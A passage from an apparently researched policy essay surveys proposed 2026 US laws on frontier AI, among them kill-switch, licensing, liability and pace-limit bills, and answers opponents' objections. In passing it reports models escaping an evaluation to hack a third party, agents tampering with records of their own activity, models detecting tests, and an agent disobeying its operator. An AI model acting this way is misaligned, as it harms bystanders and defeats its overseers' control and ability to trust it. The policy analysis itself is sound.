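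The table runs roughly from the lightest remedy to the heaviest. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. None of the bills had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Main tool | Fear it answers best | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order and September accord | Voluntary reviews; auditors hired by the companies | Misuse, especially hacking | The companies | In effect, but voluntary |
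| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Government tracking of automated AI research | Self-improvement | CAISI | Proposed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory tests | Misuse and loss of control | Department of Energy | Introduced in 2025; sponsors were seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Catastrophic risk in general | Commerce Department, with private assessors | Introduced in July; since revised |
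| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders | Loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| CLAIM Act | Lawsuits | Harm to bystanders | Courts | Proposed in October |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each release | Release of a dangerous model | Commerce Department, with private assessors | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and limits on growth | Self-improvement and loss of control | Commerce Department | Discussion draft of 2 December |
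| Sanders-Casar bill | A ban and a pause | Superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on 23 September |

### Voluntary tests and hired auditors

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If a company agrees, government specialists test its model for dangerous abilities, especially in hacking, before customers get it. The company then decides what to do about the results. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that the companies don't, but a company in a hurry can decline.

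In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines followed on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The companies agreed to these steps with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. The task force formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

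Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so hiring one is a sensible first deadline. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to a lot of bad debt. An AI auditor also depends on its client for access and permission to publish, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

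The government has some power to back its requests. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Export controls had taken two of the country's most capable models offline, although Congress had never voted on when the government should be able to do that.

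### Compulsory evaluation

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed a licensing regime in 2023, would make testing compulsory for advanced AI models. As introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing an advanced model without taking part. Companies that broke this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026.

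The FRONTIER Act's main requirements for developers would be independent audits, incident reports, risk-management plans and published descriptions of each model, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. Seven weeks later they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill.

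The bill uses the same compute threshold as California, 10^26 operations, but a different test of company size. Its higher tiers depend on what a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A laboratory with rich investors and no sales could escape the heavier duties in California, but not under this bill.

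Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The June draft would have blocked, or preempted, state laws on AI development for three years. The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place. Two other bills would also do this: the MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, which the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer drafted with the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

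The bills differ on who does the testing. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would use independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, and wanted a law to bind every company, not just the willing ones.

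In its comments on a similar blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that a government team could be faster and more independent than private assessors, because a private industry would have to start from scratch and there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. But it also warns that the value of a compulsory test depends on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI lacks the staff and tools to keep up with every release, it will have to either delay models for no good reason or approve them after a cursory check.

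Compulsory tests would also have the same faults as existing ones. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable, and making the tests mandatory doesn't fix that. The SAFE AI Act would at least require tests before a company uses a model internally, while most proposals require them only before release. Even this might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation. Testing a model's ability to hack requires giving it a chance to hack, so a law that requires more of these tests also needs rules about where they happen.

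### Incident reports and a shutdown switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, combines a duty to report with a shutdown law. The first responds to the fear that something has already gone wrong and nobody outside the company knows, and the second to the fear that outsiders couldn't stop it once they knew. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, introduced the bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

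A company must keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It must report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. If the department determines that an incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response. Because a hospital or power company may depend on the model, the department is supposed to consider steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The company must preserve the model's weights and its records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has followed the order. The department then checks that it has.

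The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Fines are up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million for other violations. The larger fine would hurt even a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day.

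The bill's definition of an incident is much broader than California's. It covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, as well as several events with no minimum harm. These include interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. If its model cost enough to train to be covered, Larkfield, the invented company whose agent burned out a water company's pumps, would have to report the agent for disobeying its operator in a setting involving critical infrastructure, even if nobody was hurt.

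The same definition leaves a large gap because it counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", so the bill might not cover it. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the bill doesn't limit "other structured testing" in that way.

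One of the two models was also unreleased. The bill defines a covered company as one that makes the technology available to others and earns at least $500 million from it, a definition poorly suited to a model without customers. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its drafters were probably thinking of models already on sale. The Department of Homeland Security could widen the definition of a covered company by rule, but changing the exception for testing would require an amendment.

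A switch also works only on computers the company controls. If thieves copy the weights, or a developer publishes them for anyone to download, no one can shut down every copy. When Lieu argued in August for passing the bill that year, he mentioned hacks by "closed-weight" models, whose weights stay with the company (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A shutdown order could work on those models if the company notices in time. The 15 days start when the company becomes aware of an incident, and Anthropic took months to discover what its models had done in April.

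In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce the Senate's own version of a kill switch bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect the bill to advance.

### Liability

Under liability rules, a company chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third party is someone outside the deal between a company and its customer, such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

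The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule could reduce how much victims have to argue about whether the company took reasonable care, but it would lead to disputes about what the company intended. For example, OpenAI had set its models to attack computer systems, but not the one they attacked. A Senate draft would instead create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

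Liability would give the power to courts, so no agency would have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. It would also attach consequences to breaching the other duties. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the backstop of the blueprint it examined, but criticizes the blueprint for reducing liability to a single principle with no workable standard.

Lawsuits are suited to harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, a tenth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to write the policy. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

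### Licensing

Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company. Under a shutdown law, a model whose safety is uncertain stays on because the government must first show that something has gone wrong. The same model would stay off under a licensing law until the company satisfied the government.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to a Targeted News Service notice, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies already treat the administration's voluntary reviews as nearly compulsory, and the bill would mainly add published criteria and a right to an explanation, or at least give Congress a chance to insist on them.

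Licensing was a respectable proposal in 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. State laws and company practice later settled on published safety frameworks instead. Companies have since become willing to discuss government powers again. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model, and would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake.

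Licensing is difficult mainly because it requires a standard, and there is no agreed test that shows a frontier model is safe. Without one, an official could refuse or approve every application, or decide according to which companies the president favours. That last possibility should worry people who fear the concentration of power. A right of appeal to a court would help, but judges would lack a standard too.

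A licence for release also does not cover a model that its developer keeps for itself. A company close to automating its own research might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it, and it would not need a licence for internal use.

### Limits on the pace

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to deal directly with how fast AI improves. Hashim and colleagues quote a passage that would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, such as computing power, and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

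The proposed limit on pace responds to a fear that safety work and government will fall too far behind. It doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous, but it needs a way to measure growth, and both compute and perplexity are seriously flawed measures. The bill leaves the choice to CAISI, so the measure can change as the technology does. This also gives a decision with major consequences for the industry to a small agency that does not yet have enough testers.

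The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic's own figure for automated research rose from 1% to 26% in less than a third of that time.

The sponsors had presented their plan more modestly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy asks only that companies show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs justifies the bill by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Neither mentions a speed limit. The discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

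### The ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have made the most restrictive proposal. Their bill, described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before starting to develop a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

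The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. No one can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so the ban is meant to stop development when one of these warning signs appears, before anyone builds a system with that capability.

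The libertarian magazine *Reason* headlined a November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. If the three traits are read literally, that charge is largely right. Several developers could not rule out in 2025 that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Taken out of context, the traits would even cover much simpler programs. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat professional poker players, partly by bluffing, and a spam filter modifies its own functions every time a user corrects it.

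Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. He also said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This explains why he wants a law, but not which existing models this one would allow. A better defence would be that banning today's frontier models is part of the bill's purpose, since someone who fears superintelligence would want the ban to cover them if they really can deceive their operators and help design weapons. But then the sponsors should say that the bill would take products used by more than a billion people off the market, and defend that.

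They could also narrow the list. California's wording covers only deception that a model uses against its own developer and that raises catastrophic risk. Similar wording would exclude the poker program but still cover an agent that hides from its monitors. For weapons, they could base the criterion on how much help a model gives beyond what a novice can already find, as OpenAI's scale does.

Even some allies want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had praised the Kill Switch Act without a similar reservation.

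A ban in one country would also leave the others free to continue. The bill would therefore require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would start even without them. Trump had told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### Self-improvement in three bills

Three of the bills address the fear that AI will improve itself without human oversight, each with a very different rule. The lightest, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to monitor how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI demand a level of human oversight. The Sanders-Casar bill would treat a system's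 capacity to modify its own functions as grounds for banning the system.

Suppose a company's agents design and run most of the experiments for its next model, and an employee approves each batch with one click. Under the monitoring bill, CAISI would learn of this and could warn Congress, but the work would continue. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would have to decide whether one click is "meaningful" oversight. It could require the company to have the employee read the plans first, or to have a person design some share of the experiments.

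The strictest bill might not cover agents that build a different model, because the company could argue that the agents have not modified themselves. But an office assistant that edits its own saved instructions to remember how a user likes her spreadsheets has arguably modified its own functions. Self-modification describes I. J. Good's self-designing machine better than it describes a laboratory of agents building a new model.

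In November, according to the *Reason* article, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This seems better targeted, but it would still need a definition of human involvement that one inattentive employee could not satisfy.

### Britain, Paris and the United Nations

In Britain, supporters of ControlAI's campaign tried to add last-resort powers over AI to a cybersecurity bill, and later put forward their own bill. As with the order in the Kill Switch Act, the government would use these powers only after other measures had failed. The powers have an extra weakness in Britain, because American companies build the leading models and run many of them outside Britain. A British minister could block access from the United Kingdom or switch off machines there, but could not stop a model running in Texas.

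International agreements could extend that reach, but those on offer impose few obligations. On 9 November 2026, six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help, because several companies suffered similar break-ins that summer and learned of them one at a time. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each company can decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

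Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can convene countries but can't compel them to accept inspections, and in his September speech at the UN, Trump had already rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some American politicians would rather start with China alone. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act this month, most of its provisions wouldn't take effect until June 2028.

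## What do opponents say, and are they right?

Opponents of frontier AI rules disagree with one another almost as much as with the campaigners. Some think there is no danger. Others accept that there is one but expect regulation to make things worse. Others want strict regulation, but of the harms AI already causes. An answer that satisfies one group may be irrelevant to the others.

### "I am the Hoax Buster"

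On 14 September 2026, days after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, President Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots "will be marching into our Cities". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, during a live interview, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

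David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September outcry was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

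Sacks is right that the campaigners have money and coordinate. The Future of Life Institute alone has received more than $600 million. But this doesn't show that the risk is invented, since campaigns against real dangers, such as cancer, are also well funded and organised.

A hoax also requires people who know their claims are false, and the evidence is against that. Alan Turing, who had nothing to sell, predicted in 1951 that machines would take control. Machine learning researchers were already reporting the same worry in the 2022 survey, four years before the supposed psyop. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, announced it before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

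Trump's own government acts as if the danger is real. In June it placed export controls on two Anthropic models for security reasons, and in his September posts he boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Five days after the first hoax post, he announced an "AI Force" that would look for "BAD" in the industry (Earle, 2026, *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*).

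The people giving the warnings are therefore not running a "hoax", but they could still be wrong about the future. Huang's milder claim, that the risks are overblown, is much harder to refute without past cases to check it against.

### Is the fear a sales pitch?

A more serious suspicion is that AI companies frighten people to make their products look powerful, or to get rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow. Economists call the second tactic regulatory capture. Sacks holds this view, but so do some people who want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

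Trump's posts contain an argument against this theory. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies would not get rich from rules that ruined them, so Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about the same rules.

Companies do sometimes ask for regulation because it suits them. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to catch up with Philip Morris's Marlboro. But the law also gave regulators real powers over cigarettes, including Marlboro. A company's motive for supporting a rule is only a reason to read the rule carefully.

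Who bears the cost of a rule is a better test of whether it protects large companies from start-ups. The heavier duties in California and New York fall only on frontier developers with large revenues, so they are unlikely to have that effect. Licensing is more likely to, because a new company may not survive the years of dealings with a regulator that a rich one can afford.

Sacks also asks why companies need Washington's permission to slow down, as reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). They don't need it, as OpenAI showed in August when it paused some of its training for two weeks. Companies usually answer that a developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals who carry on, so the danger hardly changes. A rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. This is a good reason to want a law, but it doesn't justify neglecting precautions that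 a company could take without one and still compete.

In November, people who fear AI made a similar complaint about Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings about AI. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to appeal to investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

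According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers accuse Anthropic of describing recursive self-improvement as a danger while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. They also say that it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, and the heads of ControlAI and several PauseAI groups. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and an advocate of open-source AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI's present harms, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

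Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the effort behind the statement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in its newsletter, *AISN #86*. The center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes it only as having joined a "rare coalition". Hiscott and Hendrycks count more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Some, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, may have had interests of their own. The statement did not stop the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

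The statement is strong evidence that the warnings are not just the companies' marketing. The same center published the 2023 sentence on extinction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and three years later it was telling investors to distrust his company. But the statement also partly supports the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, because its signatories believe that Anthropic makes money from its reputation for caution. The statement is weak evidence about the technology itself, because a person can sign it while thinking that the risk of extinction is nonsense.

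Resignations like Coxon's are also evidence against the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch, since he gave up shares that a successful pitch would have made more valuable. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 fits the theory badly too. Whistleblowers complained to the financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning officials about safety risks, which a company that wanted to spread fear would not have done.

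Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, is better evidence of self-interest. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said it had turned its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, so Anthropic seemed content with a weak compromise before bargaining had begun.

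### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and false information think that talk of extinction helps the companies in another way, by drawing attention away from the damage their products do now. *Nature*'s editors made this case in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risk in public). They thought such stories encouraged countries to race for a supposedly all-powerful technology and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of rules.

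Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the public is distracted in this way, in the same three experiments where headlines about extinction raised people's rating of that danger. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. If headlines about extinction distract people, those who read them should take present harms less seriously than the control group, which saw no headlines.

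In the first experiment, they rated AI's capacity to cause present harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. In the third, they rated it 0.12 points higher, a difference that could have been chance.

One result from the second experiment went the other way. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the conventional 5% limit. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

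The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, and the researchers accepted every result that would occur by luck less than 5% of the time, they could still expect three or four false discoveries (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so a single near miss that does not recur is unremarkable.

The experiments tested what happens after a person reads five headlines, so they can't show the effects of years of coverage or how ministers divide their time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

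*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether talk of extinction has increased investment, put executives in charge of the debate, or made companies and politicians focus on the future. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks.

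Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning training data to reduce bias, for example, may do nothing about a model that resists control. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. They argue from examples and do not measure how legislators spend their time, but the critics who make the accusation have not measured it either.

### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

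*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Two of the hearings were entirely about present problems, namely election deepfakes and AI's effect on journalism. The subcommittee also heard warnings about biological attacks, so in this small sample legislators paid attention to both possible future harms and those that had already begun.

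Leach is concerned about who shaped the senators' understanding. She writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her list of 21 people is more mixed. Eight came only from technology companies, among them Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and executives of Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. Three more combined industry with research, and two had left the industry. The remaining eight were four academics, three representatives of media businesses and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Nobody on the list spoke for a trade union. Elsewhere she counts ten of sixteen witnesses as industry, which does not match the list.

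She finds that industry witnesses told three stories, and that senators repeated them.

The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. Stuart Russell, an academic who fears loss of control, put the value of AI that matches human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach argues that such promises make any present harm seem acceptable. On her account, hope did more than fear to distract senators from people AI was already hurting.

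The second story is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", a belief that gives senators little reason to ask what a pause would involve.

In the third story, which Leach calls AI nationalism, American companies defend American values and deserve light regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation" of particular uses, "not regulating the technology itself". That would rule out most measures meant to prevent loss of control, because a model that escapes during training has not yet been put to any use.

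Leach overstates how much the stories excluded. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider slowing development or limiting the companies' power, but Altman had suggested a licensing agency, and Blumenthal went on to propose one that could refuse a licence. She also holds that AI models can only copy and predict and will never live up to the industry's promises. That is hard to maintain now that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts days. Her account of the pause is more convincing. Two of the witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter asking for a pause, and the subcommittee's chairman still treated it as impossible.

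Organisers can also frame a hearing through its title, before anyone testifies. A congressional hearing in March 2026 was called "Less Hype, More Help". Hype can mean exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated fears, but the title makes usefulness the subject. A witness who wants to talk about loss of control has to change the subject first, and risks sounding like part of the hype. Blumenthal, by contrast, called his hearing "Oversight of AI", which implies that someone should be overseeing it.

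### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Trump wrote in September that China was the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The serious argument behind this is that the most capable AI could give a country lasting military and economic advantages. If the United States slows down and China does not, an authoritarian government may build it first, and the world will be no safer from runaway AI. Dally made the point more moderately to the Senate when he asked for a balance between preventing abuse and "preserving the U.S. lead".

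The strength of this objection depends on how long a rule would delay American companies compared with the size of their lead. If a company needs six months to develop a model, a law that adds two weeks of tests makes development take about 8% longer. A requirement to report break-ins adds almost no delay. An open-ended pause that binds only American companies, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would eventually erase any lead. The objection is therefore strong against that bill but weak against most of the others.

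A lead in AI is also worth having only if the leader keeps control of its models. No country gains a strategic advantage from a model that escapes its developer's control, and whoever steals a model can use it too. Rules that make companies protect their models against theft would help the United States keep its lead.

Some opponents also describe China in ways that are hard to reconcile. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned Blumenthal's subcommittee against copying China's "state-driven" regulation because it does serious harm. If Chinese companies already have to obey a demanding state, American companies would not be the only ones regulated. But the two countries' rules have different aims, and censoring a chatbot's politics need not slow the development of its abilities.

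The administration itself does not put the race above everything else. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, which helps China compete. In September 2026 his treasury secretary was due to discuss AI models with the Chinese premier. Altman wrote that month that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination.

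No one yet knows whether China would accept limits and keep to them. The essay in *Qiushi* shows that the party's theorists take the danger seriously enough to write about it, but its author does not offer to slow down. An American legislator who wants a long pause has to answer this objection, and so far the only good answer would be an agreement that each side could verify.

### Fifty sets of rules

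Some opponents say they would accept a national law but not a different one in every state. A company with customers everywhere would have to follow all of them, and the cost would fall hardest on start-ups without a legal department. California could also end up setting policy for the whole country, because a developer will not train a separate model for each state. These opponents want Congress to preempt the state laws.

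Congress has been reluctant to block state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it found most burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal money for broadband. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules, except on certain subjects, including child safety.

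An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Unless Congress passes a law that overrides the state's, the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and was still in force in December 2026.

The complaint about conflicting rules is weak for frontier models. New York has adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties, and the revenue test exempts start-ups from the heavier duties. The two laws differ most in their deadlines for reporting an incident, and a company that meets New York's shorter deadline will generally meet California's too. The complaint is more reasonable for the many other subjects that states want to regulate, such as AI in hiring or insurance, where a small company may well face different rules in each state.

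There are good arguments for a national law. A federal agency can use secret intelligence about foreign hackers, and no state can negotiate with China. But these are reasons to pass a federal law, and preemption can also remove state laws without replacing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He concludes that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

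Legislators also learn what works from state laws. California's reporting rule missed the Hugging Face break-in, the most important incident of the year, and the governor has proposed a stronger rule. If Congress had replaced SB 53 with an identical federal law in 2025, every state would now have the same gap, and only Congress could close it.

### Are the underlying arguments weak?

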